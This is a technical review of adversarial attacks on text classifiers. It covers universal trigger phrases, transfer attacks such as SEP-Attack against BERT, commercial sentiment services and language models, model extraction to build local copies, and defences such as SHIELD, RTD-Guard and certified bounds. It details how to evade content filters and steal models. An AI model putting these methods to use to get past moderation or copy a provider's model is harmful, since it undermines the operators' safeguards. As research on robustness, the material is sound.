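A filter could easily catch "zoning tapping fiennes". Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, note that the words in this trigger appear an average of 14 times each in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. They instead searched a text generator's output for phrases that lowered the classifier's accuracy and had a high probability under GPT-2. One such phrase, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%. An unrestricted trigger of the same length reduced it to 16%.

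Readers judged 44% of the texts with these triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the earlier kind and 83% for unaltered text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) builds on Wallace and colleagues' method, although it describes Song and colleagues' method as an improvement.

Song and colleagues also tested transfer between an LSTM and BERT on SST-2. The table shows how much the target model's accuracy fell, apparently in percentage points.

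| Reviews | LSTM to BERT | BERT to LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13.9 | 41.3 |
| Negative | 51.2 | 25.3 |

The LSTM's triggers cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to about 79% on positive reviews and from 91.2% to about 40% on negative ones. Averaged over the two labels, accuracy falls by about 33 points in both directions of transfer. These results don't show that either model is the better surrogate, because which model's triggers transfer better depends on the label, and each figure may reflect only one phrase.

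### Does self-attention protect against triggers?

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues compared three small networks: an LSTM, a CNN and a model with one self-attention layer. They concluded that self-attention makes a model more robust to triggers. The table shows the success rates of Wallace and colleagues' method.

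| Dataset | Word vectors | LSTM | CNN | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Not pre-trained | 53% | 100% | 43% |
| SST-2 | GloVe | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Yelp | Not pre-trained | 55% | 100% | 15% |
| Yelp | GloVe | 81% | 91% | 97% |
| AG News | Not pre-trained | 30% | 100% | 2% |
| AG News | GloVe | 30% | 88% | 0% |

The conclusion holds for models without pre-trained vectors. With GloVe, the self-attention model was at least as easy to fool as the others on both sentiment datasets, and fastText gave a similar result. When Li and colleagues used BERT's output as the word vectors, attacks succeeded at most 43% of the time on any of the three designs. Pre-training can thus make a model easier or harder to fool, depending on the kind of vectors.

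Li and colleagues suggest that self-attention models rely less on accidental word-label patterns. One trigger for the LSTM on AG News was "quickinfo", which appears 1,813 times in the training data, always in business news. It looks like a fragment of a web address, and a person would not use it to identify the topic. But one Yelp trigger was "Horrible", which the filter for sentiment words had evidently missed, and a negative label is at least understandable when that word appears before a favourable review.

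Li and colleagues tested the five SST-2 words with the highest PMI as triggers. The success rates were 10% to 20% against the LSTM, 10% to 50% against the CNN and exactly 0% against the self-attention model. The zero is suspicious because their definition of success counts every text that receives the attacker's label, and a sentiment classifier would normally give that label to some texts by mistake. The self-attention model may have rarely predicted that label at all, which would not make it robust.

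Li and colleagues also found that triggers often transferred best between models with the same pre-trained vectors. On Yelp, triggers made against an LSTM with GloVe were 73% as effective against the self-attention model with GloVe as triggers made for that model. They had no effect on the self-attention model with fastText. Yuan and colleagues, however, had found that architecture matters more than word vectors. The disagreement may be partly because Li and colleagues kept the pre-trained vectors fixed during training, so models with the same vectors represented every word identically.

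### Why the same text can fool different models

These results suggest that evasions transfer because models learn the same accidental patterns from shared data. A model trained on AG News is likely to associate "quickinfo" with business news, whatever its architecture, so an attacker who discovers the association in one model can use it against another.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed a general version of this explanation for images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label y, meaning that E[y · f(x)] > 0, where y is +1 or −1. A useful feature is non-robust if the small changes allowed to the attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using such features.

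Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed training images so that a standard model misclassified them, then relabeled each image with the model's wrong answer. An image that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new model reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. It could do this only if the slight changes contained patterns that also help classify unaltered images.

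Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on such images, made with the network ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from them were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, as expected if transfer depends on shared non-robust features. Five architectures are a small sample, though, and they acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that such features were of little use to models trained on a different kind of learning task, and that adversarial examples transferred poorly between these models. Training on the same images may therefore not be enough for adversarial examples to transfer well.

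Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish data-space attacks, which change the input, such as pixels or words, from representation-space attacks, which change the numbers inside the model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks usually fail to transfer unless the two models' internal numbers are arranged similarly.

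The proof compares two networks that give the same output for every input but have different internal representations. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal representation and w is a set of weights. The second rotates the representation and adjusts the weights to compensate, so any change to x affects both outputs equally. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · Qδ in the second, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the best attack on the first network would on average have about 3% as much effect on the second, and would be as likely to help it as to harm it.

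In experiments, changes to pixels transferred between ten image classifiers, while changes to internal layers mostly did not. Learned vectors placed before a prompt did not transfer between independently developed language models, but they did transfer between versions of Llama 3 that came from the same starting model.

Word replacements and trigger phrases are data-space attacks, so the argument is consistent with their ability to transfer, but it can't explain how often they do. The proof gets perfect transfer by assuming that both networks produce the same output for every input, while real text classifiers label many altered texts differently. Gupta and colleagues tested no text classifiers, and Ilyas and colleagues worked only with images, where an attacker can make changes far smaller than replacing a word. Neither paper therefore shows how much of the transfer between text classifiers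 comes from shared training data rather than from shared word vectors or from treating the same rare words as unknown.

Song and colleagues' triggers also transferred between two LSTMs trained on different film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points. The models therefore didn't need to share training texts, although both datasets consist of English film reviews and may well contain many of the same accidental patterns.

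## SEP-Attack: attacking a target through a group of other models

Yuan and colleagues turned the errors of several surrogates into fixed replacement rules that apply regardless of the rest of the text. An attacker can instead search for changes to each text separately, using a group of surrogates in place of the target. Kwon and Lee (2022) did this in *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems*, using TextFooler, the score-based synonym attack, to make texts that fool several models at once. They then sent those texts to another model. Because TextFooler replaces whole words, each surrogate can split the new text into tokens in its own way.

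On film reviews, the attack succeeded in 71.64% of cases. Texts made against a single surrogate model succeeded less often, in 19.01% of cases with a CNN, 24.29% with an LSTM and 44.96% with BERT. Part of the gain may come from heavier editing, because fooling several models usually takes more changes than fooling one.

Later figures for TextFooler are much lower. When Liu and colleagues limited it to changing at most 15% of the words, it fooled BERT on only 19.1% of MR sentences and 37.4% of IMDB reviews. They attribute this partly to TextFooler going through the text only once. They presented SEP-Attack as their alternative at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026.

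### How SEP-Attack builds its candidates

SEP-Attack first assigns a weight to each surrogate. Some surrogates probably resemble the target more than others, but an attacker who can't query the target can't learn which. The attack therefore tries several very different sets of weights.

It generates random weight vectors, each with one number between 0 and 1 per surrogate. It then picks a varied subset with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that favours items unlike one another. The probability of picking the subset E is

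P(E) = det(K_E) / det(K), with K = W · Wᵀ

The rows of W are the weight vectors, and K_E is the submatrix of K for the chosen vectors. The determinant of K_E is close to zero when the chosen vectors point in nearly the same direction. With two surrogates, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01. As printed, the formula fails whenever there are more weight vectors than surrogates, because det(K) is then zero. The standard version divides by det(K + I), where I is the identity matrix, and ranks subsets in the same order.

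Liu and colleagues describe the weights as representing how well each surrogate transfers. But the calculation uses no information about the target, so the weights vary without measuring transfer to it.

For a text X with the correct label y and a weight vector w, the attack computes a confidence margin:

δ(X, y, w) = Σₙ wₙ · [Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, y′)]

Mₙ(X, y) is the probability that surrogate n gives to the label y, and the maximum runs over all other labels y′. The bracketed term is the correct label's lead over the most probable other label, and it is negative if the surrogate misclassifies the text.

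Suppose ALBERT assigns an altered positive review a 0.9 probability of being positive, RoBERTa 0.8, an LSTM 0.3 and a CNN 0.4. The positive label's leads over the negative label are then 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. With equal weights of 0.25, the margin is 0.2 and the group still favours the correct label. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the margin is −0.32, so the same text counts as a success. Changing the weights therefore changes which texts the search finds.

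For each of four weight vectors, SEP-Attack runs ten rounds of these steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how low the margin falls.
2. It works down the ranking and replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with whichever synonym lowers the margin most. It stops when it has changed 20% of the text, which is more than the final limit allows.
3. It tests the effect of putting each original word back, restores the one that leaves the margin lowest, and repeats this until the share of changed words is down to 15%.

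In a 100-word review, SEP-Attack changes about 20 words and then restores about five of them. Maheshwary and colleagues' label-only attack also restores words, but it has to query the target to do so, while SEP-Attack uses only its surrogate models.

Changing too many words at first lets words enter the text even if they were ranked too low, and drop out if they were ranked too high. The ranking still relies on deletion, which Liu and colleagues criticise in TextFooler. Their pseudocode computes the ranking from the original text in every round. They also meant to enlarge small differences between the words' scores, but their printed formula shrinks them, probably because a minus sign is missing.

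### Choosing ten of the 40 candidates

Four weight vectors and ten rounds give 40 candidates, of which the attack submits ten. To choose them, it makes small variations on each candidate. It picks some of the changed positions at random and puts a close synonym at one position at a time. It then scores the candidate by its variants:

τ(X′) = −(1/|B|) · Σ δ(X̃, y, w̄)

B is the set of variants X̃, and w̄ gives every surrogate the same weight. A high τ means the variants also fool the group of surrogates.

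This should help because the target's scores will resemble the group's without matching them exactly. Suppose one candidate has a margin of −0.5 but its variants average +0.1. Its success depends on its exact wording, and a slightly different model may well classify it correctly. A second candidate has a margin of −0.3, and its variants average −0.25. The surrogates misclassify those variants too, so a small difference between the surrogates and the target is less likely to make the attack fail. Liu and colleagues took the idea from image attacks.

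The number of variants is 2% of the text's length, rounded up. An average IMDB review has five, but a typical MR sentence or AG News item has only one, which gives little information about the neighbourhood.

### What each step contributes

Liu and colleagues removed or adjusted parts of the attack and measured its success against BERT:

| Version | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 58.8% | 93.0% or 99.1% |
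| Random weights instead of varied ones | 57.3% | 89.7% |
| No check of variants | 58.4% | 92.7% |
| First changes 17.5% of words instead of 20% | 50.2% | 86.7% |
| First changes 22.5% of words instead of 20% | 59.6% | 94.2% |

The paper reports conflicting Yelp results for the full attack, with 93.0% in the main results table and both tests of the settings, but 99.1% in the test that removes steps. The 99.1% is probably a copying error, because it is also the attack's result against BERT on IMDB.

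If 93.0% is right, checking the variants adds only 0.4 percentage points on AG News and 0.3 on Yelp, or one or two texts out of 500. Varying the weights adds 1.5 and 3.3 points. Raising the share of words changed at first from 17.5% to 20% had a much larger effect, increasing the success rate by 8.6 points on AG News and 6.3 on Yelp, although the final limit stayed at 15%. Liu and colleagues did not test the attack without excess changes, so the full value of restoring words is unknown.

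Raising the excess from 17.5% to 22.5% also increased the running time, from 16 to 30 seconds on AG News and from 207 to 289 seconds on Yelp, presumably per text.

The SEP-Attack experiments always used four surrogates. In image attacks, a larger group improves transfer but needs more computing. The method in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) avoids the extra computing by drawing a different small set of models from a larger pool at each step. With four models at a time from a pool of 20, transfer was 8.5% higher than with existing attacks that used the same amount of computing. SEP-Attack varies only the weights of the same four models, so it can't exploit weaknesses that none of them has.

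### Success against BERT, the LSTM and the CNN

The tests used BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. Whenever one was the target, the other four served as surrogates. Liu and colleagues took 500 test texts from each dataset and allowed the transfer attacks ten tries at the target and the query-based attacks 100 queries.

In the table, BBA is an attack that trains its own model using the target's scores, and HQA-Attack is the label-only attack that comes first in the OASIS chain.

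| Attack | Calls | AG News: BERT | LSTM | CNN | IMDB: BERT | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 58.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues' rules | 10 | 22.4% | 23.5% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| Kwon and Lee's attack | 10 | 12.7% | 6.4% | 16.3% | 37.4% | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BBA | 100 | 40.5% | 44.3% | 49.2% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 56.9% |
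| HQA-Attack | 100 | 33.0% | 36.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 42.4% | 31.5% |
| TextFooler | 100 | 18.8% | 29.4% | 23.1% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 10.2% |

SEP-Attack had the highest success rate against all three targets on all four datasets. Its lead was smallest on short texts, where an attack can do more with 100 calls. On MR, it fooled the LSTM on 78.5% of sentences, compared with 76.1% for TextFooler. TextFooler's success rates on IMDB were low mostly because of the 100-call budget.

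An attack succeeds if at least one of the ten candidates fools the target. For BERT on AG News, the average candidate's success rate could be anywhere from 5.9%, if only one candidate worked on each successful text, to 58.8%, if all ten did. The difference matters less to a spammer who can send ten versions of a message than to someone who gets only one try because the first blocked post loses them the account. Counting success this way also complicates the comparison with Kwon and Lee's attack, since TextFooler normally produces one altered text and Liu and colleagues don't explain how it used ten tries.

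The texts probably contain many changes, because SEP-Attack doesn't stop when a label flips. Most candidates should end up close to the 15% limit, which is about 32 words in an average IMDB review. TextFooler changed only 3.5% to 6.1% of the words in its original IMDB test. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings, and some of their examples are doubtful. In one film review, "good" performances became "adequate", which is fainter praise, and in a news item "organisation" became "organisms".

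When BERT was the target, the surrogate group still included two closely related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Yuan and colleagues had found that examples transfer about twice as well within the BERT family as from LSTMs or CNNs. But the LSTM and the CNN were easier to fool than BERT on AG News, even though the group contained no models closely related to them, so related surrogates can't fully explain the attack's success. Liu and colleagues did not test BERT with only an LSTM and a CNN as surrogates, which would have shown how much the related models helped.

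Some entries in their results are unreliable. They report the same three success rates for TextBugger, another score-based attack, on Yelp as on MR, but with the LSTM and CNN figures swapped.

### Alibaba, Google and three language models

Commercial services give a more realistic test because the attacker doesn't know how the provider built or trained the model. Liu and colleagues attacked the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud with 100 Yelp reviews, using ALBERT, RoBERTa, the LSTM and the CNN as surrogates.

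| Attack | Calls | Alibaba | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 64.1% | 75.3% |
| Kwon and Lee's attack | 10 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues' rules | 10 | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| LeapAttack (label-only) | 100 | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| HQA-Attack (label-only) | 100 | 55.4% | 37.1% |

The percentages suggest that Alibaba's service had classified 92 of the 100 reviews correctly and Google's 97. SEP-Attack fooled Alibaba's service on 59 reviews and LeapAttack fooled it on 55, a difference that could easily be chance. Against Google's, SEP-Attack succeeded on 73 reviews and the best rival on 36, a convincing lead even with so few reviews. Providers can replace such models at any time, and Liu and colleagues give no version or test date for either service.

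They also attacked three language models with the same kind of surrogate group. The table shows SEP-Attack's success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Target | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 38.7% (81.6%) | 65.0% (94.2%) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 41.6% (75.0%) | 72.9% (93.6%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% (82.4%) | 64.4% (95.0%) |

The other two transfer attacks never exceeded a 22.3% success rate. All three language models were harder to fool than BERT, which SEP-Attack fooled on 58.8% of AG News texts and 93.0% of Yelp reviews. The language models probably worked from instructions rather than training on these datasets. If so, the attack doesn't depend entirely on surrogates trained on the same texts as the target. Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, though, if the edits changed what a review says.

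GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, this version of Mistral from 2023 and Llama 3 from April 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current language models would respond.

### Adversarial training and SHIELD

Liu and colleagues tested two defended versions of BERT. They trained one on adversarial examples from HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, and protected the other with SHIELD, which Thai Le and colleagues introduced in 2022. SHIELD replaces a model's last layer with several prediction layers and mixes their outputs partly at random, which makes the scores harder for an attacker to interpret.

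| Target | AG News: SEP-Attack | AG News: best 100-call attack | IMDB: SEP-Attack | IMDB: best 100-call attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 58.8% | 40.5% | 99.1% | 45.4% |
| HotFlip-trained BERT | 33.3% | 30.0% | 85.4% | 45.2% |
| BERT with SHIELD | 47.1% | 41.6% | 97.9% | 37.8% |

Adversarial training cut SEP-Attack's successes on AG News by over two fifths, leaving it barely ahead of BBA. The surrogates had ordinary training, so their errors may be more like those of an ordinary BERT than those of an adversarially trained one. On IMDB, however, the attack still fooled the adversarially trained model on 85.4% of reviews.

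SHIELD lowered the success rate of all six query-based attacks on IMDB, but it lowered SEP-Attack's by only 1.2 points. This fits the way SHIELD works. It makes the target's scores unreliable, which hinders an attacker who uses them to search, but SEP-Attack searches on other models. Randomness in the target may even help an attacker who has ten tries.

### Detecting altered texts

A defender can also leave the classifier as it is and try to catch adversarial examples on arrival. RTD-Guard, the detector by Zhu and colleagues, needs no access to the classifier's weights and no adversarial examples to learn from. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose original training task was to spot words that another model had replaced. ELECTRA picks the five most suspicious tokens, and RTD-Guard masks them. It then computes

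S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)²

where c is the label predicted for the incoming text x, xᵐ is the masked text, and f gives the classifier's score for that label. RTD-Guard flags the text if S exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the score.

In one news item, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's label changed from science and technology to world news, which scored 0.54. After masking, science and technology scored 0.96, so world news scored at most 0.04. S was therefore at least 0.25, well over the threshold.

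Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on four word-replacement attacks against BERT, including TextFooler and PWWS, using the AG News, IMDB and Yelp datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 96.3% to 100% of the altered texts. An earlier method with similarly limited access, which replaces rare words with common synonyms, caught 62.1% to 91.0%. Checking 2,444 news items took 35.3 seconds, about four times as long as classifying them.

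A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem. If 100 of 10,000 texts were adversarial, the detector would catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 ordinary texts, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. The detector also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text.

Zhu and colleagues did not test transfer attacks. Their method assumes that adversarial examples are fragile, because an attack usually pushes a text just past the boundary between two labels. SEP-Attack doesn't stop at that boundary, and it tries to choose candidates that still work after small changes. Masking five tokens might not undo 32 replacements in a long review. But heavily altered texts also contain more odd words for ELECTRA to find, so the outcome is hard to predict.

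### Limiting how much a synonym can change the output

Certified defences aim for a mathematical guarantee that no replacement from a given list of synonyms can change the label. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, proposed a training method built on a growth bound matrix, M. Each entry M_ij is at least as large as the steepest slope of a layer's output F_i with respect to the input number x_j, over all permitted inputs. If a synonym changes the word vectors by δ, then

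|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij · |δ_j|

For example, if the entries for one output are 0.5 and 0.2, and a synonym changes the two input numbers by 0.4 and 0.5, that output can change by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. During training, the method adds the sum of all the entries to the model's error, which favours weights that keep the bound small.

On IMDB, this raised a CNN's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 76.3% and an LSTM's from 0.2% to 76.8%, and slightly improved both models' clean accuracy. Interval bound propagation, an older certified method that tracks the range of possible values through the network, cut the CNN's clean accuracy by eight points and took more than 11 times as long to train the LSTM.

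Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for a model that uses BERT, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. But they derive the bound only for LSTMs, CNNs and a sequence model called S4, and they describe using BERT to supply word vectors to an LSTM or a CNN. A bound on the LSTM or CNN doesn't limit how much a synonym can change BERT's output, so it gives no guarantee for the whole model.

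The headline figures aren't guarantees either. Bouri and Saoud call 84.3% on IMDB "certified robust accuracy", but it is the accuracy under one attack, PSO, which searches over combinations of replacements. Another attack might succeed on a text where PSO failed. Certified accuracy would count only texts for which the bound rules out a change of label.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) extended the method in *S-GBT* by also limiting curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. They add a second term to the bound, ½ Σ T_ijk · |δ_j| · |δ_k|, where T limits the second derivatives. They say this gives tighter guarantees, but it can't tighten the bound as stated, because M already limits the slopes everywhere. The first term is sufficient, and the second only makes the total larger. Any benefit has to come from the effect on training.

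Bouri and colleagues' results look much better than those of the earlier method, but the two sets of figures appear to be based on different texts. Bouri and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only on texts that the model had first classified correctly. Bouri and Saoud apparently used a random sample of all texts, and the later paper reprints their figures unchanged. Multiplying the newer figures by clean accuracy makes the two sets roughly comparable. The table does this for PWWS.

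| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, 2025 method | Clean accuracy, 2026 method | Under attack, 2025 method | Under attack, 2026 method, as reported | Under attack, 2026 method, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 88.4% | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 72.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 73.0% | 66.4% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58.4% |

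After the adjustment, the newer method is behind in all four rows for this attack and for the other two tested. Limiting curvature may therefore have made the models less accurate without making them more robust overall.

Both methods cover only replacements that keep the number of words the same, and an attacker doesn't have to use the defender's list of synonyms. Neither paper tests a transfer attack. Their attacks search using the target's own scores. Training a model to react less to each word may make those scores less informative without removing all the errors. SEP-Attack could still find such errors through its surrogates, as it did against SHIELD on IMDB.

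## Training a local copy of the target and attacking the copy

SEP-Attack's surrogates learned from labelled texts, so they were not trained to reproduce a particular target's mistakes. An attacker who can query the target can instead use model extraction, also called model stealing. The attacker sends many texts to the target, records its answers, trains a local copy on the pairs and uses that copy as the surrogate. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea to 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models through their prediction services. A year later, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used copies to make adversarial examples that fooled image classifiers.

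Researchers usually judge a copy by its accuracy and by its agreement with the target, the share of test texts to which both give the same label:

agreement = (1/n) · Σ 1(f(x) = g(x))

Here f is the target, g is the copy and n is the number of test texts. The copy's accuracy matters most to someone who wants to stop paying for the service. An attacker who wants to fool the target needs the copy to agree with it, especially on altered texts, but researchers normally measure agreement on unaltered ones.

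### Random words as queries

The queries don't have to make sense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied a sentiment classifier built on BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. Some of their queries were random words, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the target rated 76.5% negative. Others were sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers trained a second BERT-large on the target's answers to 67,349 queries. Those queries would have cost about $62. The target's accuracy on SST-2 was 93.1%.

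| Queries | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, with scores | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Wikipedia sentences, with scores | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences, labels only | 91.3% | 94.2% |

Because there are only two labels, these figures also show how many of the target's mistakes the copy repeated. The target was wrong on 6.9% of the texts. For random words, the copy was also wrong on about 70% of those, or about 4.8% of all the texts. Some of them may be hard for any model, and Krishna and colleagues give no comparison with a BERT that never saw the target's answers.

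Random words work only in large numbers. With a tenth as many queries, the copy's accuracy was 75.9% using random words and 89.6% using Wikipedia sentences. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, found that random words did not work well with only a few hundred queries. They instead used a language model to pick Wikipedia sentences related to the target's task, grouped similar ones and sent one from each group. With 360 labels from a BERT model trained on AG News, their copy agreed with it on 81.9% of test items. They also copied a hate-speech detector built on GPT-3.5, using about 1,530 queries, and in the best of ten runs a RoBERTa copy agreed with it 85.4% of the time.

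### Making adversarial examples on the copy

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, added the second phase. Their targets were four BERT models that returned a probability for each class. Two classified sentiment, in Trustpilot and Yelp reviews, and two classified topics, in AG News items and blog posts. He and colleagues assumed the attacker had none of the target's training texts, so they queried the AG News model with other news articles and the other three with Amazon reviews. In the main tests, they sent as many queries as there were texts in the target's training set.

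| Dataset | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy with a tenth of the queries | Copy with five times the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 22,142 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 80.0% | 85.8% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| AG News | 112,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 36.8% | 92.8% |

At Google's prices, the main set of queries would have cost from $7 for the blog model to $520 for the Yelp model. Copying the blog model failed with a tenth of the queries, which left only about 710 answers for ten topics. With half the usual number of queries, the copy of the blog model reached 84.6% accuracy when the queries were Amazon reviews, but only 32.9% when they were news articles.

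He and colleagues used the copy's gradients to find the words in each text with the most influence on the correct label, then put typing errors in those words, such as "0h" for "oh" or "agg" for "egg". The table shows how often the target misclassified the altered texts. The rates in brackets are for five times as many queries.

| Attack | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
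| Typos chosen by gradient | 48.6% (47.3%) | 35.5% (43.3%) | 47.5% (53.6%) | 64.9% (76.5%) |
| DeepWordBug | 18.4% (18.2%) | 18.5% (25.7%) | 25.6% (35.3%) | 52.9% (67.8%) |
| TextBugger | 21.3% (21.1%) | 16.3% (21.3%) | 16.1% (24.7%) | 41.2% (62.7%) |
| TextFooler | 27.5% (27.1%) | 17.3% (21.9%) | 18.5% (24.9%) | 34.7% (64.4%) |

He and colleagues treat the first row's lead as evidence that having a copy makes the target more vulnerable. But the results of the other three attacks also changed with the number of queries used to train the copy, so those attacks evidently ran on the copy too. The table therefore shows that one attack transferred better than three others. It lacks a comparison with a BERT trained on ordinary labelled news. Yuan and colleagues found 39.6% transfer within the BERT family, which suggests that such a surrogate might do nearly as well as the copy.

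Heavier editing may explain part of the lead, but He and colleagues don't report how many words each attack changed. The lowest rates may reflect little transfer, since the Trustpilot model misclassified 14.5% of unaltered reviews, not far below DeepWordBug's 18.4%.

Better copies did help on three of the datasets. On Trustpilot, where the extra queries hardly improved the copy, transfer didn't improve either.

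### When the copy and the target have different architectures

He and colleagues tested eight pairs of targets and copies on AG News, using the main set of queries.

| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
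| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

With BERT-base as the copy, changing the target lowered the copy's accuracy by at most 1.2 points but lowered transfer by 5 to 20 points. Against RoBERTa-large, the attack's success rate fell by more than two fifths. A copy's accuracy therefore poorly predicts how well its adversarial examples will work.

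In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021), BERT-base copies of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet were only 0.4 to 1.5 points less accurate than their targets on Trustpilot. The paper uses the copies to infer private details about the people who wrote the training texts, so it reports no transfer rates.

A stronger model is the better choice for stealing a classifier, but an attacker trying to evade a filter should try to match the target model. On MNLI, a sentence-pair task like SNLI, Krishna and colleagues got a more accurate copy of BERT-base from BERT-large (76.3%) than from a second BERT-base (75.7%). The larger copy was also slightly more accurate in He and colleagues' test, but its adversarial examples fooled BERT-base 37.2% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the matching copy.

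A close match between copy and target explains the 59.3% for the two large models better than He et al.'s conclusion that more capable targets are more vulnerable. The other rows don't support that conclusion, since the larger version of every target was harder to fool than the smaller one when the copy was BERT-base.

Two BERT-base models also share their pre-trained weights and tokenization. RoBERTa and XLNet split text differently from BERT, which probably weakens an attack made of typos. But transfer also fell between BERT-base and BERT-large, which use the same word pieces, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

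All the models in these pairs are pre-trained transformers, so the tests don't show how well a CNN or an LSTM could copy BERT. A result from Krishna and colleagues suggests that the copy would be poor. They used BERT-large's answers to train QANet, a question-answering network without BERT's pre-training. Trained on the original questions, QANet scored 79.5 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Trained on queries built from Wikipedia text, it scored 58.9, while a BERT-large copy trained on the same kind of queries scored 86.1.

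### Blurring or hiding the target's scores

The operator of a service can make its answers less informative. He and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first changes the temperature τ in the formula that turns a model's raw scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

With raw scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.60 at τ = 5. As τ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1, so the service in effect returns only a label. The second defence adds random noise of size σ to the probabilities, and strong noise can also change the label. The table shows the transfer rate of the typo attack, with the defended target's accuracy in brackets.

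| Defence | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% (85.5%) | 35.5% (95.6%) | 47.5% (94.5%) | 64.9% (97.1%) |
| Labels only | 40.2% (85.5%) | 21.6% (95.6%) | 33.0% (94.5%) | 51.4% (97.1%) |
| τ = 5 | 58.7% (85.5%) | 36.1% (95.6%) | 53.3% (94.5%) | 66.7% (97.1%) |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 49.7% (85.4%) | 25.4% (95.5%) | 35.4% (94.3%) | 52.2% (95.4%) |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 28.3% (63.2%) | 16.6% (87.8%) | 20.0% (76.4%) | 32.8% (62.2%) |

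Returning only labels, without scores, cut transfer by 17% to 39% without reducing the target's accuracy. Krishna and colleagues had rejected this defence because it barely affected their copy's accuracy. The copy's accuracy fell little here too, by 2.6 points on the blog posts and less than one point on the other datasets. Hiding the scores therefore does little to prevent theft of the model, but it does help against evasion. Raising the temperature backfired on all four datasets.

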